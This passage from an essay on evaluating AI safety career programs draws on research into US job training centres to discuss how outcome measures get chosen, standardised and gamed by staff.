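Occasional careful studies could show which inexpensive measures are worth tracking. Heckman and colleagues recommended long-term research to find short-term measures that predict real effects. Barnow and Smith's preferred reform was to build random assignment into the program's normal operations, with a modest share of applicants receiving only basic services. If that proved impossible, another of their options was to judge centres on things participants can assess well, such as waiting times and courtesy, and to stop treating job figures as evidence of impact.

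Common standards would at least stop each program from choosing its own definition of an AI safety job. In a retrospective on its funding for career programs, Coefficient Giving said that applicants tracked outcomes very differently and that it was considering an internal project to set and share clearer standards. Thomas-Walters quoted this in September 2026, and Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published any standards since.

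If AI safety training programs adopt common definitions of outcomes, those definitions will probably need revising. American training centres had common definitions from the start, and their staff kept finding weaknesses that the officials who wrote the rules had not foreseen. Heckman and colleagues warn that a measure can become less closely related to real benefits after it is introduced, as staff learn all the ways to raise it. A study that validates a measure this year may therefore need repeating once grants depend on the measure.
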